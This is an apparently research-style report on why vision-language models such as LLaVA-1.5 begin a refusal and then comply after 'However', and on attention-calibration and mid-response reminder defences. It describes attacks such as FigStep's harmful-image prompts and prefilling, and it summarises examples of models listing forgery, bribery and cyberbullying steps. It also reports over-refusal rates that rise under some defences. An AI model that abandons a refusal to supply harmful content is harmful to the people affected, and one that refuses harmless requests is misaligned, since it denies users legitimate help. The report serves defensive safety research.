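# Fading safety signals in vision-language models and the use of attention calibration to sustain them

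## How a vision-language model processes an image, a safety prompt and its own response

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and responds in text. Its developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and whoever deploys it can add a safety prompt, which accompanies the user's request and instructs the model to answer harmlessly. Even so, the model sometimes refuses, writes "However", and then gives the harmful content.

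Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, give an example from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. Asked for ways to exploit loopholes in the driver's licence system, the model wrote that it "cannot condone or encourage illegal activities", went on with "However", and listed forgery and bribery. Ding and colleagues had themselves put the words "As an AI assistant," at the start of the response, which is not quite the same as a safety prompt in the input. The added words did help. On the harmful requests of SPA-VL, a safety test set of images with questions, they cut the share of unsafe responses from 46.04% to 30.94%. With 265 requests in the set, that is a fall from 122 unsafe responses to 82. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, describe the same turn from refusal to compliance when the instruction stands in the prompt. (The opposite order also occurs: Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025),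 in *The Safety Reminder*, found models that comply first and object later.)

Zhu and colleagues explain the turn away from refusal by the model giving less and less attention to the safety prompt as it works. In their account, this weakens the safety signal, meaning whatever in the model pushes it towards refusing, until the signal can no longer sustain the refusal.

Ding and colleagues interpret the pattern differently. They call the added opening "shallow alignment" because it sets the style of the first words but does little to control what follows. On this account, the opening's influence need not fade, because it may never have extended past the first sentence. Telling the two accounts apart requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

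### From image to next token

LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, is far from the current frontier, but much of the research on this question uses it, and its design is simple. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which uses a small two-layer network to connect the CLIP image encoder to the Vicuna language model. LLaVA-1.5 comes in two versions, one using Vicuna with 7 billion parameters and the other using Vicuna with 13 billion.

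The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 24 rows of 24 squares, each 14 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The connector converts these vectors to the format that Vicuna uses for text, producing 576 image tokens. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into words and pieces of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each.

Image tokens and text tokens then form one sequence. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the order as system prompt (general instructions from whoever deploys the model), image, user's instruction, and response. Image tokens made up 64% of the input on average in the paper's sample of tasks, so a safety prompt of a sentence or two is a small part of what the model processes.

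Unlike a text token, an image token need not match any entry in the vocabulary. Ding and colleagues suspect that this lets harmful images bypass refusals the model learned from text. When they replaced each image token with the nearest text token, the rate of unsafe responses on SPA-VL fell by about 7%. Fading safety signals may therefore not be the only cause of unsafe responses, and some failures may begin before the safety prompt has any effect.

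The sequence passes through the layers of the language model, 32 of them in the 7B version. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each adds its result to the vector it received, so information from an early layer can persist into later ones. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, and "internal state" here means these vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the response is complete.

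### Attention

The attention formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each token's hidden state a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ meets the key of token $j$ in a dot product, which gives the attention score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the vectors. (Without the division, scores would grow with $d_k$: if the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$.) The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

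$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. One head may give the safety prompt a large weight while another gives it almost none, so any single figure for "attention to the safety prompt" is either averaged over heads or taken from selected ones.

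In each head, a token's attention weights sum to one. Suppose a token can attend to only three keys, one each from the safety prompt, the image and the question, and only the safety prompt key's score changes.

| Scores (safety prompt, image, question) | Weight on safety prompt | Weight on image | Weight on question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

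The image and the question have the same scores in both rows, yet each loses about 30% of its weight. Raising attention to the safety prompt therefore takes attention from something else, possibly the image or the question the user wants answered.

A safety prompt's attention share is the sum of the weights that a token gives to all of the prompt's tokens. A large share does not necessarily mean a large effect on the response, because a large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes very little to the weighted sum.

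### What each token can draw on

Language models use causal attention, in which a token "may read from the past and present, but not from the future" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on the theory of deep learning). Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the attention score to minus infinity wherever the key belongs to a later token, so that its weight after softmax is zero.

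The position of the safety prompt therefore matters. If it is in the system prompt, before the image and the question, the image and question tokens can attend to it, but its own hidden states contain no information about them. If it comes after the question, its tokens can attend to the image and the question, but the hidden states of those earlier tokens are the same as they would be without it. The response can attend to the safety prompt in both cases. Papers are not always clear about which arrangement they use. Zhu and colleagues describe prepending the safety prompt, but its text includes "Answer the above QUESTION", which fits a position after the question.

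The model runs in two stages. During prefill, it processes the system prompt, image tokens and question together. During decoding, it writes the response one token at a time. The model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed and reuses them, which avoids recomputing them for every new token. *AirCache* (2025), a paper on compressing these stored keys and values, describes this process. A model with 32 layers stores 32 sets of keys and 32 sets of values for each token.

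Because the model stores keys and values, a change made during prefill also affects decoding. Suppose an engineer places the safety prompt before the question and makes the question's tokens attend to it more strongly in layer 10. Layer 10's keys and values stay the same, because the layer computes them from its input. But the layer's output changes, which changes the hidden states of the question's tokens from layer 11 on and the keys and values that those layers store. Every token of the response then uses these changed keys and values, even if the engineer does nothing more during decoding.

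Information can reach a response token through intermediate tokens, without direct attention to its source. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports an experiment that blocked all attention from response tokens to image tokens, so visual information could reach the response only through the question's tokens. In both LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, another vision-language model, those tokens held a general description of the image. This result does not establish whether a safety prompt leaves a similar trace in the tokens after it. If it does, the prompt could still influence a response token that barely attends to it.

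### Two kinds of fading

A safety signal can fade across layers, weakening from earlier to later layers while the model processes one token, or along the response, weakening from the first generated token to later ones. Both kinds of fading can occur in attention or in internal states, so a description of fading has to include both the direction and the quantity measured.

The refusal that gives way after "However" is a change along the response. To explain it, Zhu and colleagues plot attention to the safety prompt in LLaVA against layer depth and find that it falls. They infer that the signal weakens during decoding, but a decline across layers is not evidence of a decline along the response. For example, every response token, from the first to the two-hundredth, could give the safety prompt 30% of its attention in layer 5 and 5% in layer 30. Attention would then fall steeply across layers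 but stay constant along the response. It could also fall along the response while staying constant across layers.

Attention to the safety prompt also falls for different reasons across layers and along the response. While the model processes one token, it can attend to the same set of tokens in every layer, so a fall across layers must come from changed scores. The set grows as the response gets longer. Adding a fourth key with a score of 2 to the first row of the table, as if the model had written one more word, lowers the weight on the safety prompt from 0.24 to 0.15, although its score is unchanged. A long response could therefore dilute attention to the safety prompt, but it doesn't have to, because each new token has its own query and therefore its own scores. Only measurements at successive positions can show whether dilution occurs.

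A drop in attention to the safety prompt from earlier to later layers may be harmless. If the early layers have already added the prompt's content to a token's hidden state, later layers need to attend to the prompt less.

### What training and the safety prompt each contribute

Refusal training changes the model's parameters, while a safety prompt changes only the input. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how safety prompts affect eight text-only models. They gave the models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, matched in form and length, with and without safety prompts, and compared the hidden states at the last input token. The hidden states for harmful and harmless questions were already separated without a safety prompt. Adding one did not noticeably widen the gap, so the models' recognition of harm stayed about the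 same, but it moved both groups in a direction in which refusals become more likely.

One of the eight models was Vicuna-v1.5, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5. It complied with 21% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt, and with 2 to 5% when given one of three safety prompts. The prompts also raised its refusals of harmless questions from 1% to between 5 and 8%. These figures are for Vicuna before an image encoder was attached. Ding and colleagues found that training a language model to become a vision-language model weakens its refusals, even on requests without an image. A safety prompt therefore has weaker refusal behavior to build on.

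Instructions still steer current vision-language models. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) kept the image, question and parameters fixed and added only an instruction to abstain when unsure. Three models then declined to answer more often. However, the instruction concerned uncertainty, and the questions were harmless.

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of a safety prompt depends heavily on the model. They asked models to mark the answer to a harmful question with a box on the image. A general instruction to refuse dangerous requests raised the refusal rate on their direct-harm test from 74.1% to 88.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 7.7% to 20.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but VisionReasoner-7B's rate fell from 3.9% to 2.7%. A prompt that offered dummy coordinates as a way to refuse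 raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 9.7% to 39.5%, and training that model on examples of refusal brought it to 96.5%.

The dummy-coordinates prompt also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's over-refusal rate, the percentage of harmless requests it refuses, from 0.0% to 43.7% on questions that called for an answer in text. After the refusal training, the rate was 2.0% on the same questions, but on a separate test set, MOSSBench, it rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. A method that strengthens a safety prompt may also increase over-refusal.

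Two further measures concern harmful requests. The unsafe response rate is the percentage of all responses that a judge model, a second language model trained for the purpose, labels unsafe. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that count as answered, which papers determine differently. Tang and colleagues use a judge model. Zhu and colleagues search the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count the attack as successful if they find none. The two measures can differ widely. For LLaVA-1.5-7B without any defence, Zhu and colleagues report an unsafe response rate of 46.04% on SPA-VL and an attack success rate of 72.45%. Phrase matching also misses the failure this report examines. The driver's licence response contains "I cannot", so it counts as a refusal even though it also includes forgery and bribery.

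## Checking whether a refusal lasts to the end of the response

When a model stops refusing partway through a response, the change is visible in the text, so the first check needs only the model's responses and no access to its attention or hidden states. In this section, "safety signal" means the sentences in which the model refuses.

### Running the test

The test has to allow long responses. If generation stops after 64 tokens, a model that would refuse for 70 tokens and then comply looks like one that refused throughout. *SafetyReminder*, the AAAI-26 conference version of the study by Tang, Xin and colleagues, allowed 256 tokens. The tester should also run the same harmful requests with and without the safety prompt. If the model switches from refusing to complying just as often without the prompt, those switches are little evidence that the prompt's effect faded.

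The next step is to split each response into sentences and label each one as refusing, harmful or neutral. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of what makes language models refuse, counts a sentence as refusing only if the assistant itself states that it cannot, will not or is not allowed to do what the user asked. Warnings and disclaimers do not count, but a refusal still counts if the requested content follows it. A harmful sentence supplies part of what the user asked for, in usable form. For borderline text, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has a sensible rule that on-topic material without the actionable specifics does not count as compliance. All other sentences are neutral, including warnings, which are worth counting separately because they are easy to mistake for refusals.

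A judge model can assign the labels if people check a sample. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, the best of seven automatic judges matched human labels on 95.1% of 2,250 responses, while the two human annotators agreed on 97.9%. Those labels covered whole responses. Single sentences are probably harder to label, since a sentence like "Then wait until the office is empty" is harmful only in context.

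For each sentence that contains a refusal, the tester records the relative position, which is the index of the sentence's first token divided by the number of tokens in the response. A value of 0 is the beginning of the response and 1 is the end. The absolute position is also worth recording, because the relative position depends on the length of the response. A refusal that starts at token 12 has a relative position of 0.6 in a 20-token response and 0.05 in a 240-token response.

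The last step is to repeat the count at several length limits, say 64, 128 and 256 tokens. If the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), raising the limit only adds text to the end. Responses that refuse throughout at 64 tokens but contain a harmful sentence at 256 are reversals that the short limit hid.

The main figure is the share of opening refusals that are later followed by a harmful sentence. Comparing this share with and without the safety prompt can mislead. The prompt makes the model open with a refusal more often, and the extra refusals probably occur on requests the model nearly complied with. The model may abandon those refusals easily, so the share could rise even if the prompt's influence stayed constant throughout the response. Comparing only requests that the model initially refuses both with and without the prompt avoids this problem.

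### Why a refusal phrase is not enough

When a response refuses and then complies, the refusal phrase is still in the text, which is how the driver's licence response passed as a refusal. One of the judges in *PandaGuard* (2025), a system for testing attacks and defences, scores an attack as failed if the response begins with any of 30 phrases, including "As an AI". This judge would therefore score every response with Ding and colleagues' added opening as a failed attack, including the 82 unsafe ones.

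Searching the whole response for refusal phrases does not show whether a refusal lasts. The main judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses this method, also with 30 phrases. The paper acknowledges that the method can misclassify a response that contains a refusal phrase but still complies, and it also reports a judge model's verdicts. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), 31% of one Qwen model's successful harmful responses opened with a refusal and then completed the task, although such cases inflated the measured refusal rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

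Other recent evaluations judge what the response provides. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, instructs its judge model to record a refusal only if the response withholds substantive help, and an answer if it gives that help, with or without caveats. It still uses a phrase list to measure over-refusal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal and gives separate scores for how far a response legitimises the harmful aim and how far it enables that aim.

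These verdicts show whether a response contains harmful content, but not where in the response it appears. A response that complies from the first word gets the same verdict as one that refuses for three sentences and then complies, though only the second could be a case of fading. The sentence labels distinguish the two cases.

### Safety wording at the start and the end

Tang and colleagues ran something close to this test in the first version of their study, from June 2025. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on two sets of harmful requests that hide the harm in the image. In FigStep (350 images), the image shows a harmful heading above an empty numbered list, and a harmless-looking text prompt asks the model to fill in the items. In MM-SafetyBench (972 images), a harmful phrase appears under a generated picture. The researchers searched each response for strings that express refusal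 or disapproval and recorded their relative positions at several response length limits. As the limit rose, the strings became more concentrated towards the end.

The AAAI version plots where safety wording appears in responses to a harmful dataset and under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model. Safety wording was common at the start and end of responses and scarce in between, and the attack moved it towards the end. Tang and colleagues call this delayed safety awareness and argue that the model's awareness of harm is temporarily suppressed and returns late in the response.

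A warning at the end of a response suggests that the model's ability to recognise the request as harmful was suppressed, meaning that it was present throughout but for a while did not affect the text. The parameters, the image and the request are the same at token 200 as at token 20, so if the model had lost this ability, nothing from the user could have restored it.

However, the response itself changes as the model writes it. A FigStep request contains no harmful text, but once the model has answered, the harmful content is in plain words, which text-based refusal training covers better than pictures. Tang and colleagues suggest that information from the image passes into the text in this way. If so, the model may be recognising the harm for the first time rather than reviving an earlier safety signal. Against this, the AAAI version reports that hidden states for harmful and harmless requests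 were distinguishable when generation began and became less so midway. That fits suppression better, though it is evidence about internal states and not about wording.

The strings can also match text that isn't a refusal. Besides "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", the list includes "dangerous", "illegal", "avoid" and "It is important to note". In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA gives eight steps for cyberbullying and closes by advising the reader to avoid such activities. Under the strict definition, that response contains no refusal. In another, LLaVA's harmless answer about whether a dog and a cat get along also ends with a sentence containing "it is important to note". Some of the late peak may therefore come from LLaVA's tendency to end with a caveat. Counting the strings in responses to harmless requests would show how much, but the plots cover only harmful ones.

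The plot also pools responses, so the peaks at its two ends may come from different ones, with some refusing at once and others complying and then adding a warning. The June version partly addresses this by examining only responses that a judge model labelled harmful, and it finds that safety wording appears in more of them as the length limit rises. However, longer responses also have more room for a word such as "avoid" to appear.

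Qwen2-VL's system prompt included an instruction to answer "while being safe", but LLaVA's included only instructions to be helpful, detailed and polite. LLaVA's safety wording still thinned out in the middle of its responses, and a fading safety prompt can't explain this because LLaVA didn't have one.

### Explanations that do not involve a fading prompt

#### Training that changes mostly the first tokens

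An influential account from 2024 places the weakness in refusal training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base versions of the text-only models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with versions trained to refuse. On 330 harmful instructions, the trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then took harmful answers to the same instructions and measured, at each token position $k$, how far the two versions' next-token predictions differed:

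$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would. The trained Llama's attack success rate (the share of outputs GPT-4 judged harmful) was 42.1% when they supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when they supplied the first 40. Further training on examples that start harmfully and switch to a refusal reduced these rates to 2.8% and 4.5%.

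This explains why a response that starts badly continues badly, but it is less helpful for explaining why a refusal gives way. Qi and colleagues also made the base Llama, which had no refusal training, begin with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate was 14.4% with "I apologize" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even without refusal training, the model almost always kept to a complete refusal. Ding and colleagues' opening, "As an AI assistant," may have had less effect because it doesn't commit the model to anything.

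#### The pull to continue

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why training changes mostly the first tokens. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a language model's tendency to carry on in the direction the text has already taken. Formally, for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Training then has little to work with. Let $A$ be the matrix that describes how the next-token probabilities respond to small changes in the scores behind them. Its size satisfies

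$$\lVert A \rVert_F^2 \le 1 - p(y_{t+1})^2 < 2\varepsilon,$$

so a model that is nearly certain of the next word barely changes at that position. The learning happens at the start, where the model is still unsure whether to refuse.

The condition is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but they argue that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary language. The limit on $\lVert A \rVert_F^2$ is 0.02 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but it rises to 1 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which any softmax satisfies. They accept that the data support only a weaker version of the assumption.

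Their experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. They cut a refusal off at a random point, added the opening of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary refusal training produced harmful output in 76.6% of cases when the added text was 25 tokens long, and in 85.8% when it was 100. Adding recovery training like that of Qi and colleagues lowered these rates to between 18.4% and 34.3%. Training on refusals with harmful text inserted at the worst of 32 random points lowered them to between 2.7% and 5.9%. The differences were similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it.

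So even a long refusal offers little protection once harmful text has begun. But the experimenters wrote the harmful text in that case, whereas in the responses at issue the model itself writes "However" and turns from refusing to complying. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier text should make that turn less likely, so it explains what happens after the turn but not the turn itself. It also doesn't easily explain late warnings, unless harmful steps followed by a caveat are a familiar pattern from the training text.

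#### Failure at the first token

Reasoning models, which write out a line of thought before they answer, may fail earlier still. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) compared three DeepSeek-R1 models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. In the reasoning models, a refusal signal in the hidden states dropped at the first generated token. Across 100 harmful prompts, the gap between the paired models widened at that token by 189% of the signal's average size for the 8B pair, 100% for the 14B pair and 20% for the 7B pair.

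The behavioural evidence comes from forcing the models to begin their reasoning with the word "Safety". This cut the 8B model's share of unsafe responses on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 37.38% to 4.47%, and the 7B model's from 49.20% to 20.13%. Longer phrases, up to "Let's think about safety first.", did no better overall. But the first token does not fully determine whether a model refuses, since most responses began with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they ended in a refusal. The 8B model's safety signal also dropped on harmless requests.

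Yang and colleagues then trained a single vector placed at the start of the reasoning, with the model frozen. Unsafe responses fell to 2.2% for the 8B model and 4.8% for the 7B model. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, the over-refusal rate rose from 5.2% to 11.6% for the 8B model and from 13.2% to 37.2% for the 7B model. When they trained the vector at the very front of the prompt instead, 41.9% of the 8B model's responses and 64.9% of the 7B model's were unsafe, more than with no vector. A signal at the front may lose its influence before the response begins, or a single vector in that position may be hard to train.

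#### Telling the explanations apart

All three studies used text-only models, so their relevance to vision-language models is an inference. The explanations disagree about how the risk of a reversal changes as a refusal goes on, so the sentence labels can be used to compare them directly. For each sentence position, the tester divides the number of responses that turn harmful there by the number that reached it without having turned harmful earlier. Suppose 100 responses open with a refusal and 30 of them stop after one sentence. If 20 of the other 70 turn harmful in the second sentence, the risk there is 29%. If the remaining 50 all continue and 5 turn harmful in the third sentence, the risk drops to 10%.

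| Explanation | Expected order of sentences | Risk of reversal as the refusal goes on |
|---|---|---|
| The safety prompt fades along the response | Refusing, then harmful | Rises |
| Training changed mostly the first tokens | Harmful from the start, if the opening is not a refusal | Low once the refusal phrase is complete |
| The pull to continue | Whichever kind came first | Falls or stays low |
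| Failure at the first token | Harmful from the start | Few refusals to reverse |

If the risk of a refusal failing rises as the response goes on, that would support the fading explanation, but it would not show whether attention to the safety prompt had dropped. A risk concentrated in the second sentence would fit Ding and colleagues' view that an added opening never affected anything beyond the first sentence.

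### Inserting a reminder during the response

Tang and colleagues built a remedy on the idea that the model's internal signal of harm can be recovered. They train a soft prompt of four vectors, which enter the sequence like tokens but correspond to no words. After every 16 generated tokens, the system tentatively adds the soft prompt to the response, and a small classifier computes a harm score from the resulting hidden state in the last layer. If the score is above 0.8, the soft prompt stays and the model continues from there, usually with a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes the soft prompt and generation continues as before.

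Only the detector and the soft prompt are trained, while the vision-language model stays frozen. The detector learns from 256 harmful and 256 harmless text prompts. The soft prompt learns from another 512 examples, in which each harmful request comes with the beginning of a harmful response, so that it learns to make the model switch to a refusal partway through. One part of its training objective rewards hidden states that the detector can classify correctly, and another rewards writing the refusal.

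The table gives attack success rates, here the percentage of responses that the judge model Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful. The average covers three sets of harmful requests and three optimised attacks. The researchers appended the written safety prompt to the user's request.

| Model | Defence | FigStep | SPA-VL | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 74.9 | 45.6 | 76.1 |
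| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Written safety prompt | 72.0 | 9.8 | 60.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Learned reminder | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 26.6 | 1.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Written safety prompt | 4.6 | 0.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Learned reminder | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

The reminder had little effect on LLaVA's results on MM-Vet, a 217-question test of general ability. LLaVA's score went from 27.9 to 28.0, and its refusals of these harmless questions rose from five (2.3%) to eight (3.7%).

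The written prompt worked well for LLaVA on SPA-VL but hardly at all on FigStep. Fading could contribute to this gap, since FigStep's prompts ask for about 100 words on each list item and so draw long responses. But FigStep also puts the harmful content in the image, where the model may never notice it.

In the June 2025 version, Tang and colleagues compared positions more directly by also training a soft prompt of eight vectors to stand before the user's request, where its influence could fade over the whole response. On ordinary harmful requests it did about as well as the reminder: LLaVA's average attack success rate was 3.92% with the prompt in front and 3.22% with the reminder, according to a different judge model, MD-Judge. With images optimised to make the model comply, the rates were 61.79% with the front prompt and 3.59% with the reminder. There is thus no sign that the front prompt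 wore off on ordinary requests, but intervening later had an advantage when an attack had pushed the model into a compliant start. The front prompt also cut Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score from 59.0 to 31.3.

The AAAI version also tested the two parts of the training objective separately, on four of the six tests. Without a defence, LLaVA's average attack success rate was 78.4%. A soft prompt trained only to make hidden states separable lowered it to 74.7%, one trained only to produce the right text lowered it to 19.7%, and one trained on both objectives lowered it to 6.2%. Separable states were evidently not enough to make the model refuse. Tang and colleagues suspect that the soft prompt learned to satisfy the detector without changing what the model would write. The result also weakens the claim that the method revives the model's safety awareness, because a soft prompt trained on refusals may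 be adding an instruction to refuse instead of strengthening one the model already had.

With periodic checks, up to 16 tokens of harmful text can appear before the first check. In the cyberbullying example, the model had begun its first step when the reminder took effect. A response of 256 tokens goes through 16 checks, and each is another chance for a false alarm. In the June version, the detector caught 98.5% of harmful prompts for LLaVA, but 12.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Generation slowed by about a tenth.

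*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks the partial answer at every token. A linear classifier reads the last layer's hidden state and estimates whether the next step will be unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the system switches on a LoRA, a small set of trained additions to the model's weights, for the next eight tokens. Each new estimate above 0.8 restarts the count. The researchers trained the LoRA to follow a risky beginning with a short transition and then a safe answer. As in the Safety Reminder, the original model stays frozen.

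Ma and colleagues paired the same prompt with a safe and an unsafe beginning of an answer to test whether the classifier responds to the answer or only to the request. The classifier caught 92.0% of the unsafe beginnings, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct, so it must be using information from the answer. In actual use on harmful benchmarks, most alarms still came from openly harmful requests, and between 3.87% and 7.95% of alarms were false.

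The gains are smaller than the Safety Reminder's because the models are newer and start out safer. Without any defence, Qwen3.5-9B gave safe responses to 95.47% of SPA-VL's 265 harmful requests. SafeRI raised this to 99.25%, reducing the number of unsafe responses from 12 to 2. The model's average over five safety benchmarks rose from 86.56 to 88.88, while its average on three general benchmarks fell from 67.85 to 67.64. On a sample of 20 harmful requests, responses took 18.7% longer with SafeRI.

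Ma and colleagues also left the LoRA on for the whole response. The safety average rose slightly further, to 89.41, but the general average dropped to 60.44. On XSTest, where a model must answer harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones, the score fell from 90.50 to 81.33.

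## Measuring how much attention the safety prompt receives

The text of a response can show that a model stopped refusing, but a tester has to record the attention weights to find out whether the model was attending less to the safety prompt when that happened. In this section, "safety signal" means the attention that the safety prompt receives.

### From weights to a share

Let $S$ be the positions of the safety prompt's tokens. When the token at position $t$ attends to the tokens before it, layer $l$ and head $h$ give the prompt the attention share

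$$\pi^{l,h}(t) = \sum_{j \in S} a^{l,h}_{tj},$$

a number between 0 and 1. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads in each, so every token has 1,024 of these shares, and a response of 256 tokens has 262,144. A curve of "attention to the safety prompt" has to summarise them, and the choice of summary can decide whether the curve falls.

Collecting the shares takes some effort because fast attention code such as FlashAttention never writes out the full matrix of weights. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) therefore ran their models in a slower mode that writes it out. This requires access to the model itself, so outsiders with only API access can't do it.

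The tester also has to choose which tokens' attention to measure. Only the response's tokens can show whether attention fades as the response goes on, and it is easy to pick a token one position off, because the model generates each token using the query of the token before it. The attention weights used to generate "However", for example, belong to the preceding token, usually a full stop. Gupta and colleagues saw this in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose attention to a picture of a strawberry was high while it produced the word "strawberry" and still high one step later, when that word was the input.

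Averaging over heads can hide a change in the few heads that matter. Suppose 1,023 heads give the safety prompt 1% of their attention throughout, and one head gives it 90%. If that head drops to 10%, the average falls from 1.09% to 1.01%, which looks like noise. The maximum over heads would catch the drop, but it could miss a decline in all the others. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) plotted both the average and the maximum for attention to images in eight vision-language models. Both fell as the response went on, so the choice mattered little there.

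Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention whatever they contain, and they often sit at the start of the input. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the marker that opens the input received about 30% of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention. The marker carries no information about the request, and blocking attention to it for the whole response did not reduce the model's accuracy at naming a fruit, which rose from 64.9% to 71.1%. If the safety prompt comes first and the tester counts this marker as part of it, most of the measured share may have nothing to do with safety. Leaving such tokens out of $S$ avoids this problem.

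Gupta and colleagues instead subtract from each part of the input its mean attention over all steps and all responses. An attention sink with a constant share then has a value of zero, leaving only changes in attention. This is suitable for studying fading, but it discards the absolute level of attention, so a prompt whose share falls from 40% to 38% looks the same as one whose share falls from 3% to 1%.

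Responses also differ in length, which matters when a tester averages over many of them. Sammani and Deligiannis lined responses up by token position and kept each position that at least 20% of them reached. The late part of a curve averaged this way describes only the long responses. This could be a serious problem for a safety test, since refusals that hold are probably shorter than answers that comply. The curve could then fall simply because the refusals had ended.

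### What equal attention predicts

The simplest explanation for why the safety prompt fades over a response is that attention is spread over more tokens as the response grows. If every token received equal attention, a 40-token safety prompt alongside 576 image tokens and 60 question tokens would start with 40/676 of the attention, or 5.9%. After 500 generated tokens, its share would be 40/1,176, or 3.4%.

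In general, the safety prompt's share is $m/(n+t)$, where $m$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $n$ is the number in the whole input and $t$ is the number generated. The share falls to half its initial value only when the response is as long as the whole input.

| Generated tokens | Share with the image (676 input tokens) | Share without the image (100 input tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 40.0% |
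| 20 | 5.7% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| 500 | 3.4% | 6.7% |

With an image in the input, this kind of dilution is too slow to explain a refusal that gives way after a sentence or two. By token 20, the safety prompt has lost only 3% of its initial share of attention. Most of the dilution comes from the image, before the model has written anything. A low initial share might make the model less likely to refuse, but it doesn't explain why the model would start refusing and then stop.

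Real attention is far from equal, so the tester needs a way to separate dilution from a change in the scores. Write $P$ for the sum of $e^{s_{tj}}$ over the safety prompt's tokens, $R$ for the same sum over the rest of the input, and $G$ for the sum over the generated tokens. Then

$$\pi(t) = \frac{P}{P + R + G}.$$

The share can fall because $G$ grows or because $P$ shrinks relative to $R$. Dividing the prompt's share by the share of the whole input cancels $G$ and gives $P/(P+R)$. If this ratio stays level while $\pi(t)$ falls, the response is drawing attention from all parts of the input in equal proportion. If the ratio falls too, attention within the input has shifted from the safety prompt towards the image or the question. The tester should compute the ratio for each head before averaging, because $G$ doesn't cancel if the shares are averaged over heads first.

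### GuardAlign's plot

Zhu and colleagues base their diagnosis on a single plot, which shows LLaVA's attention to the safety prompt falling in deeper layers. A second curve, with GuardAlign's calibration, stays roughly level. The paper does not state which attention heads or query tokens the curves cover, or how many requests they are based on.

The plot supports the claim that attention to the safety prompt fades across layers, but the paper concludes that calibration keeps the safety mechanism active "regardless of generation length". The paper doesn't identify which tokens are attending to the safety prompt. They could be the question's tokens, and the plot would then describe the model before it had generated any text.

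The second curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because GuardAlign works by raising the safety prompt's attention scores in the middle layers. GuardAlign should therefore increase attention to the prompt whether or not fading causes unsafe responses.

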